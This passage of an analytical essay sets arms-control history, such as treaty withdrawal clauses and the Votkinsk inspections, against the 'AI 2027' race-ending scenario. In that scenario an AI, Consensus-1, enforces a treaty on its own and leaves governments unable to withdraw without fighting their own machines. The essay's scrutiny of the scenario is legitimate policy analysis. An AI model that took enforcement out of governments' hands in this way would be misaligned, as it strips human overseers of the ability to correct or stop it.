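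A party can also leave a treaty without breaking any rule. New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Each side could judge for itself whether that had happened. The INF Treaty required six months' notice, and the chemical and biological weapons conventions have similar clauses. Governments insist on these clauses because they can't foresee how their circumstances will change, and perhaps neither superpower would have signed a treaty without one.

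The mechanism in *AI 2027* is meant to close both gaps. Consensus-1 would respond to a violation itself, without waiting for a government to be willing to act. It would also make withdrawal impractical, since a government that wanted to leave would have to fight its own machines. Nothing in the history of arms control shows that two great powers would knowingly agree to this, and every treaty described here allowed its parties to withdraw.

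The arms-control record supports part of what "trust, but verify" covers in the race ending. Inspectors can count old machines, watch their destruction and monitor a factory gate, and they have done so under treaties between bitter rivals. They could probably have confirmed the removal of the chips that ran Agent-5.

Inspection protected the superpowers in 1988 because they could act on what the inspectors found. The American inspectors at Votkinsk reported to a government that still controlled thousands of nuclear weapons and could have stopped destroying its missiles the day they found a violation. In the race ending, the governments give up that option when they complete the swap.
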